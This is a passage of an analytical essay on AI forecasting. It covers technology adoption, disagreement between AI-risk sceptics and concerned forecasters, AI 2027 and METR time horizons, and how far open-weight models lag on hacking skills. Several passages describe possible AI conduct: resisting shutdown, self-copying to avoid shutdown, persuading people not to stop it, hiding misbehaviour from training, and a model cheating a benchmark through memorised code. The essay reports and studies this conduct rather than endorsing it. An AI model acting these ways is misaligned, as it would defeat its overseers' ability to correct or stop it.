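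The shortage of bombs and the difficulty of delivering them are enough to explain why the United States couldn't dictate terms before 1949. But the shortage was partly the result of political choices that a government determined to dominate the world would not have made. In August 1945, the bomb project expected to produce about three bombs a month, or 72 over two years. According to the Department of Energy, the United States built only 11 in 1946 and 1947 combined. Reactor trouble accounts for some of the shortfall, but the government also let scientists and assembly teams leave, kept military budgets low, and in June 1946 proposed putting atomic weapons under international control.

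It is harder to judge how much Truman's reluctance to use the bomb mattered, because the United States had a large, usable arsenal for little, if any, of the long period before the Soviet Union got the bomb. American planners had expected to have such an arsenal while the Soviet Union had none. One war plan assumed that the Soviet Union would have atomic bombs by 1952, and another assumed that it wouldn't have them in 1949. The Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, and the American stockpile grew from 170 bombs that year to 841 in 1952, so the three-year error in the forecast covered the years in which the arsenal became large.

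Between 1949 and 1960, the total explosive power of the US arsenal grew almost 5,000-fold. Norris (2013) points out in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical advance, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy. He concludes that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. This supports Fearon's view that a rival with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate is very hard to coerce, however many weapons the other side has.

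An AI lead might be quicker to use than the American lead in atomic bombs was. Factories had to make each bomb separately, whereas a developer can quickly copy a finished AI model onto all its suitable chips. Chips would then be the scarce resource, as bombs were for Truman. But the leader would still need a workable plan and a government willing to carry it out.

### Adoption instead of invention

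In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that long-run economic power depends mainly on how widely a country uses new technology, and less on who has it first or whose version is strongest. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, which are useful in many industries but take decades to spread, whereas the usual account focuses on which country dominates the most exciting new industry and collects the profits. In Ding's account, the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers and technicians to use these technologies throughout its economy.

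| Period | Usual explanation | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain pulls ahead, about 1780 to 1840 | Britain dominated new industries such as cotton textiles | Machinery spread through many industries because Britain had many skilled mechanics |
| The United States overtakes Britain, about 1870 to 1914 | Leadership in new industries such as electricity, chemicals and steel | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread widely, helped by practical engineering education |
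| Japan fails to overtake the United States, about 1960 to 2000 | Leadership in electronics should have put Japan ahead | Computers spread more widely through the American economy, helped by training in computer science |

A country can dominate a new industry without becoming the leading economy. By 1914, Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States had become the leading industrial economy. In the late 1980s, Japanese firms made about half of the world's semiconductors, but Japan's economy did not pull ahead in the following decade.

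Timing still matters in Ding's argument, but the important date is when a technology becomes widely used, not when it is invented. Electric power, for example, was a great invention of the late nineteenth century, but most of its effect on factory productivity came after 1914, too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain.

Three economic contests are a small sample, and a researcher who knows the winner can usually find something the winner did well. Wealth may also cause adoption, since rich countries can afford more machines and engineering schools. Finally, the theory is about economic growth over decades, whereas a country under attack next month can't wait for its technical colleges to train more engineers.

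Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Rich countries can copy an expensive innovation fairly easily if it fits their existing routines. But even a rich country may fail to adopt one that requires new training, careers and ways of fighting, and the first country to master it can keep an advantage for longer.

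Aircraft carriers required money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy mostly used carriers to support battleships. Japan and the United States learned to strike with large groups of aircraft from several carriers at once, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor in 1941. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little but requires an organisation to change how it recruits and fights. New militant groups often adopted it, but older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

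Horowitz's theory also helps explain the success of British radar. Germany had good radar sets in 1940, but Britain had connected its radar stations, ground observers, telephone lines and fighter controllers into one system that could direct squadrons within minutes. The theory is harder to use for forecasting, because an organisation's ability to change is difficult to measure before it has succeeded or failed.

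### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow this slower pattern, though they compare its likely importance to that of electricity. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a new capability affects society only after a long chain of events. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change before it makes much difference. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes only some of those limits.

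Factory electrification is the main historical parallel. Many early factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

The two authors also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but many of them may hardly use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan cited survey figures showing that 40%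 of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Those figures are from 2023 to 2025, when AI systems could do much less without supervision, so they are better evidence of how slowly people changed their habits than of how much people use AI now. The ChatGPT figure may also reflect poor product design, since use of thinking models rose sharply once OpenAI began choosing the model for users automatically.

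In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the speed of capability development matters less than most forecasters think, because governments and firms can shape the effects during the later stages. They therefore advise governments to improve society's resilience and help useful AI spread. They don't think self-improving AI would change this much, because the obstacles are outside the software. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

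One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The objection is fair because AI might later carry out its own adoption, so the slow adoption of the first electric motors is weak evidence of how AI will spread.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The possibility that AI could speed up its own adoption is central to Scott Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions*. Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the *diffusion gap* as the time from its arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs. Companies adopted computers slowly partly because they had to hire technical staff, buy specialist software and train employees. AGI could do most of that work. It might begin connecting itself to a company's systems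 the day after the company signs a contract.

The table lists his estimates for the diffusion gap mentioned earlier and for two other periods that also start when AGI arrives. Each entry is the number of years within which he thinks the event has the given chance of happening.

| Event after AGI arrives | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
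| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander expects that in most cases AI will surpass the best humans before the earlier, roughly human-level AI has finished spreading. If so, the history of electricity could be a misleading guide, because electric motors didn't become vastly more capable while factory owners were still deciding where to put them. The main reason he gives for a longer gap is regulation, but he expects some jobs to need no government approval, and success in those jobs to help AI win approval for others. He calls the figures for the last row little more than a rough combination of the others.

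The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor depends heavily on how much of the delay AI can remove. Suppose adoption would normally take 20 years, as it did for personal computers. Suppose also that half of that time goes on technical work, which AI can do ten times faster, and half on changing laws and organisations, which AI can't speed up. Adoption then takes 1 + 10 = 11 years. Even if the technical work took no time, adoption would still take ten years. For a tenfold speed-up to bring the total below three years, it would have to apply to more than 94% of the original 20 years.

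In this example, a stronger AI helps only if it can also speed up the legal and organisational changes. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of those obstacles will remain, and point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Alexander thinks superintelligent AI would be so good at organising its own adoption that this would outweigh everything else. Competition might also push firms and governments to adopt AI faster, since those that delay could lose to rivals that don't.

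AI can also matter before it spreads through the economy, as Kokotajlo argued about economic output. A single laboratory can use it to speed up its research, or a single group of hackers to attack a power grid. Atomic bombs changed world politics when one country had fewer than ten of them. Alexander thinks the easiest route to a point of no return is an AI persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it, and that such an AI might arrive before wide adoption or full superintelligence.

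## What forecasters disagree about, and how well they have predicted dates

Other people who have thought hard about AI give very different estimates from Alexander's. If they disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous, time should settle much of the argument, because one side will turn out to be wrong once the early dates pass. But if they disagree about how strong AI will become, or what a strong AI would do, those dates could pass without settling anything.

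The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has looked for the source of the disagreement. In 2022 it held a tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate prediction, mostly about world politics over a year or two. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not change either group's forecasts much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

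### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time for each. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested many of them.

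The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of the political reaction to recent AI progress, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

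Misunderstanding explains little of the gap. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written for itself. The sceptics knew that the concerned group expected AIs with many different goals to seek resources and resist being switched off. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that they distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples.

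### How much of the dispute is about dates

On some questions the two groups seem to disagree only about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30%.

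| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The concerned group thinks that if AI ever causes a catastrophe, it will do so this century, while the sceptics spread the risk over a thousand years. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

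The thousand-year question covers a longer period than the original and also counts milder harms, so the answers to it don't by themselves show that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about the date. The next table separates these two differences.

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
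| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the wider harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Counting milder harms removes most of the disagreement as a ratio, even without a longer deadline. But in percentage points, counting those harms widens the gap, and extending the deadline closes it. So the thousand-year figures can't establish that the dispute is about dates, since a sceptic who expects AI to make people miserable in 2600 doesn't really agree with someone who fears extinction in 2050.

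The 405-year gap between the two groups' forecasts of when AI will displace humans also partly reflects disagreement about how strong AI will become. Both groups expect AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, but they disagree about how much power that would give it. The concerned group thinks such a system could soon become far better and take control. Sceptics answered that the last few percent of tasks might need humans for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 and then not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Three of the 11 sceptics said that AI would never displace humans.

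Other differences have little to do with timing. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. The sceptics accepted that an AI might have goals that lead it to kill everyone, but saw no reason to think such goals were more likely than harmless ones. They also expected governments and companies to respond well to early signs of danger.

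One concerned participant attributed the gap to what each side treats as the default. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong before humanity dies out. If there are five, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, each with a 93% chance, the chance of survival is 0.93³, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% risk. The difference between these two results is almost as large as the whole disagreement, although no single probability looks extreme and neither calculation involves a date.

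The participants also disagreed about how likely very rapid economic growth was and how it would affect the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Those who thought it would lower the risk saw the growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

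### Why an answer by 2030 would settle so little

Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer to agreement. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would be answered by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then consider the risk of catastrophe.

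The best question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The table shows the answers of a typical pair of opponents, called Blake and Yael in the study.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
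| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, a kind of average, gives a 22.2% chance that evaluators find the abilities. The expected gap after the answer is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%. Most of it comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried. If evaluators do find the abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before.

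No single answer could narrow the gap much more unless the two sides already disagreed sharply about what the answer would be. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of one day putting it above 1%. If Blake had agreed with Yael that the chance of finding these abilities was 31.5%, the expected gap afterwards would still be 22.7 points, the same as today.

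The study includes an invented example of a question that would settle most of a disagreement. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their dispute is about the next few years, and it will almost disappear in 2030, when they know whether the transformation has happened.

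None of the 37 questions divided the real participants like that. This is evidence that they disagree about more than the pace of AI in the 2020s, although the dispute could still be about later decades. An uneventful 2030 would surprise neither a sceptic who expects AI to take over in 2450 nor one who expects it never to do so. The participants may also have missed better questions, and nobody asked them how they would react to several surprises at once.

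Their answers weren't very stable either. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group said two AI disasters in quick succession, the second worse than the first, would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour's thought about nearly the same question, they said 17%, which was lower than their estimate without any disasters. The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it is better evidence of what divides these two camps than of what experts in general believe.

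The question that would drive the groups furthest apart was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs.

### Predictions from 2022 and what happened

If the long-run dispute can't be settled soon, one could trust whichever side has predicted AI better so far, and the 2022 tournament provides forecasts to compare. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about AI tests, and the next table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

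| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than AI made, and the superforecasters were further off. They expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, ten and five years after it happened. The four errors aren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, and someone who underestimated those advances would have been wrong about all of them.

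The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the forecasters expected too much from clean energy, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

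This record is little help in choosing between the two camps. Participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions didn't hold systematically different views about the risks by 2100. The specialists' more accurate forecasts of AI test results are a modest reason to prefer their dates for similar tests, but they don't show whether a much stronger AI would try to kill people.

Another example comes from the 2023 study, in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems or one of Hilbert's unsolved problems. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. The median sceptic said that a "yes" would mean a 0.12% risk of catastrophe instead of 0.10%, while the median concerned participant said 20% for "yes" and 23.75% for "no". In November 2026 a proof made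 with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Millennium and Hilbert lists. Both groups had thought this unlikely even by 2030, but by their own estimates it should barely change what they think about the danger.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. It was fairly close on OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer use, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, it was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many expected developers to be reluctant to report high scores for hacking.

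### *AI 2027* and the length of tasks

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. In its scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. This was not a central estimate, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028, but the scenario included near-term numbers that people could check. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. That August, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%. Epoch AI's 2025 figure for OSWorld was at first 66.3% and later 72.6%, so agents reached the predicted level that year, but some months late.

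Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland graded the 2025 predictions in early 2026 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in the 2026 updates, when a date about three years away shifted by more than a year within a few months.

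METR's doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months help explain why such dates are unstable. They describe growth in a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, when METR reported the faster doubling, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

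Someone who extended the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have predicted a horizon of about seven hours for November 2026, and 27 hours only by December 2027. That prediction was too low by a factor of nearly four, or 13 months too late. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, but it shows that even the rule that beat the tournament's forecasters fails when the trend speeds up.

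If the faster trend continues, public models will have a horizon of about 58 hours, or a week and a half of work, in March 2027, when *AI 2027* predicts a superhuman programmer. Companies may have better models that they haven't released, and nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. As of December 2026, the scenario's most important dates haven't yet been proven wrong, but the events it predicts look more likely to come after those dates than before them. The 2022 forecasts were too slow and this scenario was too fast, so a planner can't correct forecasts by always moving their dates in the same direction.

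### Errors about dates and errors about levels

The seven-hour prediction was one mistake, even though it can be stated either as a wrong level or as a wrong date. The formula for leads, rearranged, converts one into the other:

error in date = D × log₂(error in level)

where D is again the doubling time and the error in level is the factor by which the prediction missed. The first row of the table uses this formula. The second covers a different mistake, in which the forecaster knows the pace but is wrong about which level matters.

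| Mistake | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Level wrong by a factor of 4 | Date wrong by 14 months | Date wrong by 7 months |
| AI needs a horizon of a working year, not a working month | Date wrong by 25 months | Date wrong by 13 months |

The faster progress is, the less a given mistake about capability levels shifts the predicted date. On the 3.6-month doubling trend, the horizon reaches a working month in about September 2027 and a working year in about October 2028. A forecaster who measured the trend perfectly but didn't know which of these horizons programming requires could still be a year off in predicting when AI will replace programmers.

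The Olympiad forecast was wrong only about the date, since most participants correctly expected AI to win a gold medal eventually. Errors on other questions would be harder to classify. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. If he does, they may have misjudged the speed of progress, or they may have had a more capable system in mind than he did.

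None of these results tests a forecast of how strong AI will eventually become, because every question resolved so far was about whether AI would pass some level by some date. A forecaster who believed AI would level off in 2030 could have had a perfect score, and a terrible score doesn't rule out being right about AI's eventual strength.

### Predicting the end without the date

Some people therefore argue that predicting dates is the wrong task for forecasters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, but they don't claim to know when. They say it is often fairly easy to see that physics allows something and that somebody will eventually do it, as people foresaw aircraft, nuclear weapons and journeys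 to the Moon, but much harder to predict the year.

Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur was working on the problem full time and was right that flight was possible, but his date was almost half a century too late. The Olympiad forecasts also correctly treated the achievement as possible but dated it too late.

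But aircraft and Moon rockets are famous because they succeeded. People have also long predicted cities under the sea, which physics allows, and nobody can yet say whether those predictions are wrong or merely early. Predicting that someone will build a machine is easier than predicting what will happen afterwards. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that, within ten years at most, some nuclear bombs would go off through accident, folly or madness. By 1970 he was clearly wrong, though his prediction would still be open today if he had said "eventually" instead of giving a deadline.

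Giving a date makes a prediction easier to test. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to cause a catastrophe someday or never to cause one. If the catastrophe theory implies an 80% chance of one in the next ten years, spread evenly, then five years without a catastrophe should lower your belief in the theory from 50% to about 38%. If the theory spreads that 80% evenly over a hundred years, the same five years should lower your belief only to about 49%.

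Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is even harder to test, because it applies only if someone builds superintelligence. Years without a catastrophe before then are not evidence against it. If someone does build superintelligence and they are right, nobody will be left to confirm it. Only a superintelligence that leaves people alive could prove them wrong, and that evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it.

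The sceptics' estimate has a similar weakness. The sceptics gave humanity a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the concerned group gave it an 80% chance. Seventy-odd years of survival would therefore favour the sceptics by odds of only about five to four.

People can still test the earlier steps of the argument, such as whether AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended, whether they resist being shut down, and whether training removes such behaviour or only hides it. The METR question was a test of this kind, and its small effect on the participants suggests that they put little weight on any one step. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a method which works on an AI too weak to take over may fail on one strong enough to do so. If that is true, good results with today's models are only limited reassurance. This claim also makes their theory harder to refute with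 any experiment that people could survive.

A claim that can't be scored in time may still be true. Engineers often have to judge a design before anything has collapsed, but they usually rely on theories that have been right about many earlier structures. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so confidence in the endpoint has to come from the argument itself. Rosenberg and colleagues found that informed people differ greatly in how far they trust such arguments.

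Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is a reason to want an international ban on superintelligence. But even people who fully accept it need some idea of when superintelligence will arrive, so they know whether they have two years or eight to negotiate the ban.

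## Measured warning periods between a capability's first appearance and its spread

Researchers can measure warning periods for AI capabilities that already exist, though nobody can measure in advance how long people will have to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. A new capability usually appears first in models that a few companies keep on their own computers. It spreads later, when a developer releases an *open-weight model* that has it, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the time in between an *adaptation buffer*, because society can use it to prepare for what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do.

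Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Besides MAIM, the paper proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building safeguards into them. Toner shares the worry that AI could help people attack a power grid or release a new disease. But she thinks permanent restriction would fail, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach even as the best models get more expensive.

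### Why a buffer closes

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give an example of the falling cost. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. Suppose costs keep falling at that rate, and a dangerous capability costs $1 billion when it first appears. A developer with a smaller budget then has to wait

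wait = 2 years × log₁₀($1 billion / budget)

After a capability first appears, a developer with $100 million waits two years until it can afford to train a model with that capability, and a group with $1 million waits six. But if the developer publishes its model, everyone gets the capability after two years. Restricting chips so that training costs twice as much would add only about seven months to the wait.

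Large developers usually stay ahead as costs fall. Bernardi and colleagues cite 2023 work by Pilz, Heim and Brown, who attributed the fall to better training algorithms and hardware. Large developers benefit from both. When costs fall tenfold, $10 million buys what used to take $100 million, but $1 billion buys what would have taken $10 billion. The biggest developers should therefore reach most dangerous capabilities first, which gives them a chance to warn everyone else. A small developer could still discover one first if it finds a new method, or if a large developer doesn't notice what its own model can do.

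Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are currently the best, from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid. Export controls can limit who builds the huge data centres that train frontier models, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which may be enough for an old capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best AI of a year or less before.

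She compares the problem to a world in which building an atomic bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner supports efforts to make a buffer end later or start earlier. Developers can delay a capability's spread for a while by keeping their newest models private, and better tests and forecasts can let people start preparing before the capability has fully arrived. After OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

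She admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Power and water companies might take too long to improve their security. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she is pessimistic about society's chances. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools but has no experience with machines smarter than humans.

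Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that make a harmful use less likely, those that make it fail, and those that limit the damage if it succeeds. Their examples for attacks on infrastructure include international justice agreements, AI-assisted defence, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair. The international agreements are the least likely to be ready before a short buffer ends.

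### How long recent buffers have been

The most detailed public measurement of the warning period for hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI gave AI models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months.

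AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

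Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the best closed models with an index that combines many tests of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 study. On Epoch's separate hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

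*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure. Raschka took each of the best open-weight models' scores on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

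| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open-weight models from the first half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 | 3 months |

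### Why the measurements differ

Much of the difference between estimates comes from which skill they measure. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But a British test found its hacking skills far behind those of the best closed models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The hacking figures are therefore more useful for preparing for cyberattacks, even though the general ones are more recent.

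The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so scores on those tests may exaggerate what a model can do. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a similar problem. When the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source software, code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so correcting for memorization could lengthen or shorten the measured lag.

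A single test can also give a different lag from an index. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that on one test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this test was between four and five months, rather than Barry's six to seven. AISI had called Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and had warned that it couldn't predict from its own figures whether open-weight models would match it.

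The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If a better one came out every four months, always 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb to about six months just before each release and average about four.

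The lag on release day is the one that matters for an adaptation buffer. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September, and anyone could download a model with that level of general ability on 4 November. People therefore had 64 days to prepare rather than 93.

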